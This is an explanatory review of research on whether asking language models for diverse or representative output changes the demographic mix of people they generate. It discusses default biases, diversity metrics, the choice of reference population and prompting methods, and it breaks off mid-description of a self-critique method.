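# Does asking a language model for diverse, representative options change what it generates?

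## What is a diversity instruction, and what do models generate without one?

A diversity instruction is wording in a prompt (the text a language model receives and continues) that asks for variety or balance across demographic groups, cultures or viewpoints. People add one when they want a list of experts, a cast of characters, a set of imaginary customers or a range of opinions whose entries aren't all alike. Companies also add them, often in parts of the prompt that users never see.

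In *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023) asked Flan-PaLM, a Google model, "Can you recommend a few CEOs to follow?" It recommended Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs, all white men. The request didn't specify gender, ethnicity or country, so the model filled them in.

A plain request expresses only a general wish for diversity, such as "be as diverse as possible" or, in wording that Lahoti and colleagues tried, a response "such that it has diversity." The wish can be a single adjective, as in *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026), whose prompt opened with "Brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles." The model still has to choose which attributes count, which groups to include and how many of each. A constrained prompt names the attribute and the wanted balance, as in "half of the list should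 be women," so anyone can check the result by counting.

### Who writes the instruction

The user can type a diversity instruction into the message. A company that builds a product on a model can put it in the system prompt, which is text the model receives before every conversation. A separate program can also rewrite the user's message before it reaches the model, for example by adding a gender and an ethnicity to "a portrait of a doctor". The model may then never receive a diversity instruction, only a request for a doctor of a specific gender and ethnicity.

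Where a diversity instruction is placed also affects what researchers measure. Researchers mostly use models through a programming interface, where there is normally no system prompt unless they add one. There they record the default output, which is what a model generates when the prompt doesn't mention diversity. The same model may have a different default in a consumer app with a system prompt.

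### Three kinds of diversity, and two places to look for it

Researchers use "diversity" to mean several things. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a conceptual review of how the field discusses variation in model output, separates demographic representation, cultural representation, and values and politics. Demographic diversity concerns the gender, race, age, sexual orientation or disability of the people who appear. Cultural diversity concerns whose food, manners, languages and customs the text draws on. Viewpoint diversity concerns opinions and moral or political values. A text can easily have one kind of diversity without another. For example, a panel of five invented experts can have five ethnicities and share one opinion, so a prompt that makes the panel ethnically diverse may not change the range of opinions.

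In the research Dhingra reviews, mostly from 2022 to 2025, models' defaults are narrow in all three respects. Models converge on majority groups when the prompt doesn't specify identity, they answer questions about Western countries better than those about other regions, and their default values are close to those of the United States and the English-speaking Protestant countries of Europe.

Diversity within an answer is how varied the items in a single response are, while coverage is how much of the possible range appears over many separate responses. If a hundred people each ask a model for five novelists and all get the same list of three women and two men from four continents, diversity within each answer is high, but coverage is very low because the hundred people have seen only five novelists between them. Dhingra notes that current models tend to include several perspectives in one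 response and change little from one response to the next. A request for a single character leaves no room for diversity within the answer, so only coverage can show whether the model favors one kind of person.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text.

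Suppose that only two names can follow the words "The engineer's name was": Anna, with probability 0.6, and Mark, with probability 0.4. In a thousand separate conversations, the model will produce Anna about 600 times. A setting called temperature (T) changes these probabilities before a name is picked, by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.69 and 0.31. As T approaches zero, Anna's probability approaches one, so a low temperature can turn a mild preference in the model into a near-certainty in the output.

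Separate conversations normally share no memory, so the model can't notice that the last forty engineers were women and make the next one a man. Any balance over many answers has to come from the probabilities the model assigns in each one. Within a single list, the next name can depend on the names already written, because they are part of the text the model is continuing. A model told to vary a list can therefore take its earlier choices into account, which it can't normally do across separate conversations.

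The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Then raters compare answers, and developers adjust the model toward the kind they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Without post-training, a model would not reliably follow a diversity instruction, or any other. But post-training can also change what the model generates without a diversity instruction, because developers and raters may favor some portrayals of people over others, with or without a written rule.

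### The defaults of 2023

*Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, is the largest study of open-ended prompts from this period. The researchers asked five models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) for stories of up to 100 words about Americans at school, at work and in their relationships. They used 50 scenarios, such as a doctor working an overtime shift, and wrote a neutral version of each and a version with an unequal pair, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. Each model wrote 1,000 stories per prompt, for a total of 500,000. No prompt mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and estimated race from first names, using data on how often people of each race have a particular name.

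In the neutral stories, White characters made up 71% to 84% of the total, depending on the model and setting, and no other group exceeded 13.2%. Shieh and colleagues divided each group's share in the stories by its share in the US Census, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The ratio for White characters was between 1.25 and 1.34 in the median model. Every racial minority fell below parity, with medians from 0.66 for Pacific Islander names down to 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African names, both in the workplace stories. The ratio for non-binary characters was 0.10.

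Women slightly exceeded their population share in the stories, at a ratio of 1.07. This evidence therefore supports the common view that early chatbots defaulted to white characters, but not that they defaulted to male ones. A male default fits other tasks better, such as naming real chief executives, where a model draws on who is already famous.

Minority characters appeared more often when the prompt included two characters in unequal roles, but mostly in the weaker role. The models gave the name Maria to 13,580 struggling students and 364 star students. Shieh and colleagues compared how often each group filled the weaker and the stronger role, for every combination of model, setting, race and binary gender that they could analyze. Minority characters were more often in the weaker role in 104 of 120 combinations, and White characters in 1 of 30. Claude 2.0 made male Latino students about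 1,300 times likelier to be the struggling student than the star. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the exact multiple means little because ratios this large arise from dividing by a number close to zero, when a group hardly ever fills the stronger role.

### Forty-one occupations

Two years later, the racial pattern looked quite different. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited AI-generated personas in *Generating the Modal Worker*, first released in October 2025. Personas are short profiles of imaginary people that designers and market researchers use in place of real customers. The researchers tested GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, the Chinese DeepSeek V3.1 and the French Mistral-medium. The prompt was "Generate a profile for:" followed by one of 41 job titles and "in the United States." The answer had to fill seven fields, including gender and ethnicity. They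 did not ask for balance, sent each request in a fresh conversation, and left temperature at its default.

Van der Linden and colleagues collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, which supplied 1,000. They report a total of over 1.5 million, although those counts add up to about 1.27 million. They compared the profiles with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 figures for the same occupations. Averaged over occupations and models, the profiles underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12.

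Some of the White shortfall comes from how people are counted. The Bureau's categories overlap, so one worker can count as both Hispanic and White, but the models gave fewer than 1% of their personas more than one label. The four average shifts add up to −11 points rather than zero, as one would expect if the real shares sum to more than 100%. Overlap cannot explain the most extreme results. Among Mistral's biologists, the White share was 84 points lower than among real biologists, and the Asian share was 87 points higher. Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic. Black personas were nearly absent from many occupations and appeared mainly in a few, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's output.

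The personas also varied little within an occupation, which the averages don't show. The table's middle columns give the share of the most common gender and race in the median occupation. The last two give the gap, in percentage points, between the model's share and the real one. Van der Linden and colleagues estimated this gap by regression at a typical occupation for each group.

| Model | Most common gender | Most common race | White gap | Black gap |
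|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% | −23.7 | −10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% | −44.3 | −10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% | −17.7 | −10.6 |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% | −34.6 | −11.1 |

In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender. The audit's title refers to this behavior, in which models repeat the mode, the most frequent type, where a sample of real workers would be mixed. Gemini is the exception on race. Its personas are spread across racial categories about as evenly as real workers are, but they are still not representative, because Gemini has the largest White shortfall of the four models.

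The gender a model generates most often for an occupation is not always the real majority. In 27 of 164 pairings of an occupation with a model, the majority was wrong, and 20 of those errors favored women. Real chefs are 23% women, but women were the majority of chefs in all four models. Gemini's engineers were 78% women, compared with 15% in the labor force. Whether the models overrepresent women on average depends on the calculation, so that result is less robust than the finding that outputs are concentrated. Simple differences put women modestly above their real share. A regression that pools the four models puts them 6.1 points below it in a typical occupation, while separate regressions put them above it in three models and below it in Gemini.

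### How far the defaults have moved

GPT-4 appears in both studies. Its story characters were mostly White, but its personas substantially underrepresented White workers. The version of GPT-4 may have changed between the studies, but the task also changed, so the results don't simply show that models went from too many White characters to too few within two years. The story prompts never asked about race, which the researchers inferred from names, whereas the persona prompt required the model to fill in an ethnicity field.

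Later evidence supports the suspicion that the field itself matters. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with prompts that either left out demographic attributes or demanded them. When the prompt left them out, the models usually mentioned race, religion and sexual orientation too rarely to analyze, and only gender came up often enough. A model's "default race" for a character therefore depends partly on how a researcher extracts it.

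Gender is easier to measure, and in generated fiction it has shifted toward women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only 5. All ten models generated a smaller share of men than the labor force contains. By contrast, GPT-2 XL, which predates heavy post-training, wrote male protagonists in 82% of its stories.

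Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training probably caused the change. That is a reasonable guess, but their comparison supports it only weakly, because GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text. A cleaner test would compare one model before and after post-training. The models added women in nearly every occupation but left the ranking of occupations from most female to most male roughly in line with stereotypes. In every model, that ranking matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched employment figures.

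The newest measurements point in the same direction for at least one role. In August 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported that women made up between 77% and 100% of the American CEOs that their six models invented. But no general rule holds across tasks, models or languages. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) had models predict the gender that goes with 14 US occupations, and the untuned models tended to exaggerate the real skew in line with traditional stereotypes. The stories in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) were close to gender balance, with a gap of about 2%, but the gaps between ethnic groups exceeded 10%.

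Models from different developers also differ. For *The Personality Trap* (2026), researchers had models invent a person to fit a set of personality test answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 leaned toward women, two Llama models leaned toward men, and GPT-4o made 29% of its people non-binary. None of the models produced a Muslim or a Jew. Image generators differed more sharply. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of 3,200 images, Google's generator produced mostly women from neutral prompts and OpenAI's produced mostly men. Rewording the prompt could reverse OpenAI's default, from over 90% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone".

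The prompt's language also has an effect. In a side test on one DeepSeek model, Zheng and colleagues found that women made up 68% of characters with English prompts and 43% with Chinese prompts.

Newer models do not improve steadily either. Cao and colleagues generated 10,000 personas with each of 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family, and measured how strongly identity predicted traits such as occupation and social class. Some associations weakened in one model generation and returned in a later one. The prompt contained the word "diverse," so these results do not strictly show the models' defaults, but they are an early sign that the word alone does not remove such associations.

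Models' default outputs differ widely, so the same instruction can call for different changes. If a model lists three white men, the meaning of "be more diverse" is obvious. But if its invented CEOs are nearly all women, more variety in gender would mean more men, and it is far from clear that the person writing the instruction wants that.

Researchers can test whether a diversity instruction changes what a model generates by holding the request constant, adding or removing the diversity wording, and comparing the outputs. Testing whether a change in output affects what people choose requires human participants. A person who asked for CEOs to follow may receive a list that includes three women and still follow Elon Musk, so an experiment that only counts names in model output can't show whether the instruction affected anyone's choice.

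## How is diversity measured, and representative of whom?

To compare lists written with and without a diversity instruction, a researcher has to give each list a diversity score. Several measures are in common use, and whether the instruction appears to help can depend on which one the researcher chooses.

All of these measures first sort the people in the output into categories, such as women and men, and calculate each category's share. In the formulas below, $p_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the output and $q_i$ is its share in a reference population.

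### Four measures of one list

Entropy measures how evenly the people in the output fall into the categories. It is zero when everyone is in one category and highest when all categories have equal shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A category with no members adds nothing to the sum. The highest possible value is $\log_2 k$ for $k$ categories, or 1 bit for two, so researchers often divide by $\log_2 k$ to put every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1.

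Max-gap is the largest share minus the smallest. Zero means equal shares:

$$\text{max-gap} = \max_i p_i - \min_i p_i$$

Total variation distance brings in the reference population. It is the fraction of the output that would have to change category for the shares to match. To compute it, add up the differences between the two sets of shares and halve the total, because each person who moves changes two shares, the one they leave and the one they join:

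$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Parity is one minus that distance, so a perfect match scores 1:

$$\text{parity} = 1 - \text{TV}$$

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, use normalized entropy and parity in these forms to score the physicists that models recommend.

Suppose a model lists nine men and one woman as experts in a field where 20% of people are women. The list's entropy is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits, and its max-gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Its total variation distance from the field is ½(|0.9 − 0.8| + |0.1 − 0.2|) = 0.1, so parity is 0.9. If the user adds a diversity instruction and the model returns five men and five women, entropy rises to 1 bit and max-gap falls to 0, the best possible scores on both. But parity falls to 0.7, because the list has three more women than it would if it matched the field.

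| List | Entropy (bits) | Max-gap | Parity (field is 20% women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 men, 1 woman | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 men, 5 women | 1.00 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 8 men, 2 women | 0.72 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 man, 9 women | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The first and last rows have the same entropy and the same max-gap, because neither formula depends on which group is which. An instruction that changed the output from nine men to nine women would leave both measures unchanged. That's a real risk with recent models, some of which already generate mostly female characters for certain jobs.

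Max-gap also depends only on the largest and smallest categories. With four ethnic groups, shares of 50%, 50%, 0% and 0% have the same max-gap (0.5) as shares of 50%, 25%, 25% and 0%, but their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits, respectively.

Researchers who study stories or essays often measure diversity by scoring how similar two texts are in wording or meaning. These measures work poorly for lists of names. A note in *Growing a Tail* (2024) points out that comparing names as strings of text would often pick up differences in spelling or alias rather than in culture.

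Diversity measures can't show whether more variety is good. Dhingra argues that this depends on the task's purpose, since variety is useful in brainstorming but a defect in answers to a factual question. For example, if someone asks who currently runs the ten largest banks, a list with higher entropy than the true one is wrong.

### The same balanced list every time

These measures describe the mix of groups in a list, so they can miss poor coverage. If a diversity instruction makes a model give every user the same five women and five men, each list gets the best possible entropy and max-gap, but a hundred users see only ten names in total. If the aim was to draw attention to lesser-known experts, the instruction has helped only a handful of them.

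Pooling the answers doesn't reveal the problem, because the pooled list is also half women. The researcher has to look at the names themselves, by counting the distinct ones or measuring how much the lists overlap. A standard measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of names two lists share divided by the number of distinct names across both. Identical lists score 1. Two lists of ten with five names in common score 5/15, or 0.33.

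A model might return ten women to half of its users and ten men to the other half. The entropy of gender would then be zero within each answer but 1 bit across the pooled answers. So a claim that an instruction "raised entropy" is incomplete unless the researcher states whether they averaged the entropy of each answer or pooled the answers first.

### Errors in guessing gender and ethnicity

The formulas require a category for each person, which a program usually infers from the name. It estimates gender from records of how many women and men have had a first name, and ethnicity from first names, surnames or letter patterns. For the tools that Espín-Noboa and Méndez use, the reported F1 scores are 0.95 for gender and 0.84 for ethnicity. (F1 combines the fraction of assigned labels that are correct with the fraction of each group's members that the tool finds, and 1 is perfect.) Ethnicity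 is harder to infer partly because groups share names. Williams, for example, is a common surname among both Black and White Americans.

Even random errors distort the result in a predictable direction. Suppose a tool mislabels 5% of women as men and 5% of men as women. Output that is 10% women will appear to be 14% women, because the tool mislabels more men than women. Output that is half women will still appear to be half women. An instruction that raised the share from 10% to 50% would therefore appear to have raised it by 36 points instead of 40, which is a tolerable underestimate.

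Names that the tool cannot classify are more troublesome. Researchers commonly leave them out, as Espín-Noboa and Méndez do. If the tool fails to recognize three of the women's names in the earlier list of five men and five women, the researcher counts five men and two women. Parity with the field comes out at 0.91 instead of 0.7, so the instruction appears to have moved the list slightly closer to the population when it actually moved it further away. A diversity instruction may well cause this kind of error, because it prompts the model to include names from more countries, and a tool trained on American records is likely to handle those names worst.

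A physicist's name may not indicate their gender or ethnicity, and it can't show that someone is non-binary. Espín-Noboa and Méndez describe their labels as perceived gender and ethnicity, meaning how other people might categorize someone without better information. Such labels are a reasonable way to measure how a list looks to its reader, but a weaker basis for determining the actual gender and ethnicity of the people on it.

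Zheng and colleagues did not use names. Their extraction program, a language model, assigned labels only from explicit evidence in the text, such as a pronoun or a stated religion. To check it, one of the researchers labeled 432 outputs without seeing the program's answers. Compared with those labels, the program had an average precision of 0.905 (the fraction of its labels that were right) and an average recall of 0.945 (the fraction of labels it should have assigned and did). Only one person labeled the outputs, so the check did not measure whether human annotators would agree with each other.

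Ordinary stories rarely state more than a character's gender, so half of the prompts required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. This requirement changed the characters. In a separate experiment with 6,480 outputs, women made up 79% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's characters when the prompt did not mention gender, 48% when it required the model to state only gender, and 67% when it required all four attributes. GPT-5.6's percentages varied much less, at 88%, 100% and 98% respectively.

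### Repeated runs and a control sentence

A single list is weak evidence of bias or improvement. If a model drew ten people at random from a population with 20% women, 38% of its lists would contain one woman or none. The nine-to-one list in the example could therefore come from an unbiased model, and a more balanced second list could be due to chance.

The remedy is to run each version of the prompt many times in separate conversations. Espín-Noboa and Méndez query each configuration at least 62 times over a month. For prompts that produce one character each, a hundred runs estimate a share near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, and thirty runs to within about 18. For lists, the number of conversations matters more than the number of names, because a hundred copies of one ten-name list contain 1,000 names but little more information than a single copy.

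Repetition deals with chance, but a difference could still arise because models often change their answers after any change to a prompt, even one that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers, and rewording a single sentence while keeping the gender the same changed 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate alone doesn't show sensitivity to gender.

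The size of the edit also matters. When Yang and colleagues had a small Llama model judge whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. A diversity instruction adds at least a sentence to the prompt, so the fair comparison is with a prompt that has an equally long addition on another subject. For example, "Make sure the list is diverse" could be compared with "Make sure the list is readable." *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) uses two such controls, a nonsense sentence and a neutral clinical one, both matched in length to its equity instruction.

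Repeated runs don't remove the need for a paraphrase control. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model, drawing ten samples per prompt. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers by more than the model's own randomness did, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when the edit was compared with a paraphrase of the same size.

These experiments changed patient details and writing style, not diversity instructions, and some had only 100 cases, so they could have missed a small effect. The method did detect an effect in a test on short professional biographies, where changing a person from male to female made two Qwen models lean less toward "professor" and more toward "nurse."

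The risk of wrongly crediting a diversity instruction with a change depends on which outcome is measured. Almost any added sentence may replace a few of the ten names, so a changed list is poor evidence that the request for diversity caused the change. But there is no obvious reason why an unrelated sentence would raise the share of women from 10% to 50%. A researcher who measures a change in a stated direction, and shows that the control sentence doesn't produce it, has much better evidence. Even then, the result applies only to the wording tested, and another way of asking for diversity might have a larger or smaller effect.

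### Where the target comes from

The worked example assumed a reference population with 20% women, a figure that did not come from the list. A constrained prompt includes a target. For a plain request for diversity, or a prompt that doesn't mention diversity, whoever computes parity has to get the target from another source.

Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem. In their example, six models invented American CEOs, of whom 77% to 100% were women, depending on the model. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between two categories would make them 50%. A model whose CEOs are all women has a parity of 0.33 when compared with actual chief executives and about 0.5 when compared with US residents or an equal split.

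Each model invented only 30 of these CEOs. The model with the fewest women produced 23, which is compatible with a long-run share of roughly 59% to 88%. That whole range is above all three comparators, so the models overrepresent women relative to any of them, at least with this prompt. How serious the overrepresentation is, and what a diversity instruction should do about it, depends on the comparator.

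Zheng and colleagues argue that an evaluator must make and defend four commitments before treating any distribution as a target.

The evaluator has to specify which population the shares describe, and for what purpose. An invented CEO has no true gender, so the evaluator can assess only the pattern across many characters. Zheng and colleagues assess it as a portrayal of the present-day public and set aside uses such as historical reconstruction or simulating a workforce.

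The evaluator must also decide whose representation counts, a question the paper calls the admissibility of a prior. This requires naming a population and explaining why its members have a claim to appear. Accurate statistics about a group do not establish that claim.

The third commitment is a rule for dividing the shares. Weighting every person equally gives each category its share of the population, while weighting every category equally gives them all the same share. Finally, the evaluator has to choose the data source and the categories, and decide how to map words in a story onto those categories. A census count of residents, for example, is only a stand-in for a country's "public".

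### The case for each comparator

The occupational figure, 33.0%, is easiest to justify when the output is supposed to represent real workers. A company that tests a product on simulated executives needs them to resemble its customers, which is why van der Linden and colleagues compared AI-generated personas with labor statistics. But the figure reflects the effects of schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, without distinguishing acceptable causes from unacceptable ones. A story about a CEO can describe the job accurately without matching its current demographics. Zheng and colleagues therefore reject this comparator for general fiction, but accept that an evaluator could justify it by stating that the goal is to match the workforce.

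Zheng and colleagues adopt the residents' figure, 49.8%. They reason that "a CEO in the United States" names a society, that its members have a claim to appear in depictions of it, and that nobody has given a reason to count some of them for more than others. On this reasoning, the target is the same for every job, so nurses, engineers and CEOs should each be about half women. The researchers acknowledge that others may reject the premise that residents are the relevant public. The intended readers or the speakers of a language might have a better claim in some uses. Population shares also leave small groups nearly invisible. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are about 0.2% of the US population, so they would appear about twice in a thousand stories.

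Equal shares treat every category the same and keep small groups visible. For gender, they are almost identical to the residents' shares, so the choice between the two matters little. It matters more for religion. With the seven categories in the study's US data, equal shares would make Hindus and Jews 14.3% of characters each, against 0.9% and 1.7% of residents. The result also depends on how the categories are defined. Splitting Christians into Catholics and Protestants would raise their combined share from one seventh to one quarter, even though the population is unchanged.

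Entropy describes how evenly options are spread without using a reference population. But anyone who treats higher entropy as better has chosen equal shares as the target, because entropy is highest when the shares are equal. The same is true of anyone who treats a lower max-gap as better.

A fourth option is to overrepresent groups deliberately, to make up for past exclusion. Zheng and colleagues don't oppose this, but they point out that "more visibility for minorities" is not yet a target. It doesn't specify which groups gain share, by how much, or which groups lose it. In the field with 20% women, counting each woman twice would give a target of 33% and counting her three times would give 43%, and both fit the general aim of correction.

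### How much the choice matters

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench, to test how much the verdict depends on the comparison used. In July 2026 they had six models write 51,840 short stories and character sketches, covering six jobs in 12 countries or regions. They ran each combination of model, place, job, format and type of prompt 30 times. The main results cover race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and come from the prompts that required the model to state these attributes. The headline score excludes gender.

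The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another distance between two distributions. It is the entropy of the average of the two distributions minus the average of their entropies:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common. In the ten-expert example, the nine-to-one list is 0.014 from the field and the five-to-five list is 0.073 from it.

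The table gives each model's average distance from equal shares and from resident shares, starting with the model closest to resident shares. The last column gives the average amount by which the distance in a single comparison (one attribute, place, job and format) changed when the researchers switched between equal and resident shares, using the same stories.

| Model | Distance from equal shares | Distance from residents | Average change per comparison |
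|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.508 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.486 | 0.554 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.487 | 0.556 | 0.311 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.493 | 0.561 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.558 | 0.599 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.536 | 0.606 | 0.333 |

The models were far from both resident shares and equal shares. A model that matched the residents exactly would have had an average distance of about 0.03 by chance. Replacing resident shares with equal shares lowers the overall averages only modestly, because large rises and falls in individual comparisons cancel out. Zheng and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for an acceptable distance. Depending on the model and threshold, the replacement moved between 12.8% and 40.0% of the weighted comparisons from one side of the threshold to the other.

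Sexual orientation contributes most to the distance from residents, with averages between 0.776 and 0.933. In the surveys behind these targets, 94% to 98% of people are heterosexual, so distances this large mean that the models made very few of their characters heterosexual. This isn't good evidence of the models' normal behavior, because the prompt required the story to state the character's orientation, and a writer given that instruction may infer that the orientation is meant to be noteworthy. The experiment shows that the comparator matters a great deal for these outputs, but not how much it would matter for stories that people actually request.

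Distance from the target measures unfairness only if the target is the right one and unfairness means departing from it. A model could match the population perfectly and still give every minority character the weaker role, a pattern that Shieh and colleagues found in the 2023 stories.

### What users say they want

Another way to choose a target is to ask people. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, recruited 719 US participants, representative in age, sex and ethnicity. The participants first estimated 15 statistics, such as how many firefighters out of ten are men. Nine of the questions were decoys to hide the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of ten people from one category: CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners (apparently meaning kindergarten teachers), thieves or terrorists.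 The images ranged from no women to ten, and the participant indicated which mix they considered appropriate.

On average, people wanted the images to resemble the world as they saw it. In all six categories, the preferred mix leaned away from an even split and toward the gender that participants thought was more common. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the average preference did not differ significantly from the average belief. Women and men gave similar answers, as did people with low and high scores on a scale of sexist attitudes.

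At the individual level, only 26% of participants chose exactly the proportion they had estimated. Another 5% chose equal numbers, 12% chose a majority of the less common gender, and 14% wanted all ten people to be of the more common gender even though they knew the real group was mixed. Most of the rest stayed on the same side of 50% as their estimate without matching it, often missing by a single image. Richter and colleagues reasonably suspect that some of these people had forgotten their earlier answer, which would make 26% an underestimate. After adjusting for the type of category, participants whose estimates were 10 points higher preferred proportions that were only about 4.5 points higher.

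Participants' preferences differed most from their beliefs for CEOs. They thought that 80% of CEOs were men, but their average preference was about 14 points lower, or roughly 34% women. That is almost the share of women among actual chief executives in the labor statistics. The match does not show that participants wanted accuracy, because they believed the true share was 20% and preferred a higher one. A designer who wants to follow users therefore has to choose between their beliefs, which may be mistaken, and the statistics, which users would presumably accept if they knew them.

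The experiment covered only gender and used pictures of groups. The preferences it found may not carry over to text, because a person who asks for a story about one CEO sees a single character, not a group of ten whose mix they can weigh. The experiment also recorded which image people found appropriate, but not whom they would follow, hire or vote for after seeing it.

Richter and colleagues write that knowing what users expect does not settle what is ethically appropriate, and that designers may have good reasons to put an ideal ahead of users' wish for realism. They ask designers who do so to state the value judgment openly. For a diversity instruction hidden in a system prompt, that would mean telling users which groups it favors and what proportions it is meant to produce.

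## Does asking for diversity change which people a model names?

Requests for real people are a harder test of a diversity instruction than requests for invented ones. A model can make an invented engineer a woman by changing a pronoun, but to add a woman to a list of real physicists, it has to name an actual woman who works in physics. Researchers therefore need to check both whether the mix of people changed and whether the new people exist.

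Two studies cover this in detail, one of a single model in 2023 and one of 22 models in late 2025. In the first, a plain request for diversity had almost no effect. In the second, it made lists more diverse by gender but not reliably by ethnicity, and often made them less accurate.

### Flan-PaLM and 105 professions

Lahoti and colleagues wrote ten question templates, such as "Name some ___ that inspire you," and filled the blank with 105 professions, from archaeologists to YouTubers. They put the questions to the largest version of Flan-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. A program found the names in each answer and looked up each person's gender and ethnicity in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about well-known people and things. This avoided guessing gender and ethnicity from names, although such databases cover some groups poorly.

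Lahoti and colleagues report that in an average default answer, about 99% of the people shared a gender and about 98% shared an ethnicity. The average entropy was 0.02 bits for gender, where an equal split between women and men would score 1 bit, and 0.04 bits for ethnicity.

Those percentages slightly overstate how uniform Flan-PaLM's lists were, because only 26% of the default answers named anyone. A model can reply "Yes" to "Can you name a few CEOs?", and the researchers scored an answer without names as if everyone in it had the same gender and ethnicity. If the 74% of answers without names all count as 100% one gender, the rest must average about 96% for the overall figure to be 99%, which is still very one-sided. An answer that names only one person also has an entropy of zero, because a single name can't show any diversity.

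The researchers then compared several ways of getting more varied answers. The simplest was an added instruction to write the response "such that it has diversity." Another was the sentence "Let's think step by step," which often improves a model's answers to arithmetic problems. A third put five worked examples before the question, each pairing a question such as "Do you know any singers?" with a long and mostly varied list of names. A variant added a few sentences of reasoning before each list. The researchers also adapted Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, and gave the model five examples of suitable critiques and revisions. Finally, they tested their own method with and without those same examples.

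The last two columns of the results table show each entropy score divided by the share of answers that named anyone, which gives the average for those answers alone.

| Method | Answers naming anyone | Gender entropy | Ethnicity entropy | Gender, answers with names | Ethnicity, answers with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 26% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Plain request | 24% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
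| Step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Worked examples | 80% | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 86% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Constitutional AI with examples | 56% | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| New method, no examples | 93% | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| New method with examples | 96% | 0.49 | 1.08 | 0.51 | 1.13 |

Lahoti and colleagues conclude that the plain request failed to show any improvement. The gender results support this, since the score rose by only 0.01 bits, but the conclusion slightly understates the change in ethnicity. Among answers that named someone, ethnicity entropy rose from 0.15 to 0.42 bits, a real but small change. For comparison, a list with nine people of one ethnicity and one of another would score 0.47. Three-quarters of the answers still named nobody.

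The worked examples had a much larger effect than the request, but they also gave the model more to imitate. Some of the sample lists had more than 20 names, so the model could have copied their length as well as their mix of people. Singers and scientists appear both in the examples and among the 105 test professions, so for those questions the model could have repeated names from the examples.

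### Criticize, rewrite and vote

The new method, which Lahoti and colleagues call collective critique and self-voting, uses the same model at every stage:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. The researchers ask it to identify ways in which the answer lacks diversity and to suggest an improvement. They sample this step five times, so they get five different critiques.
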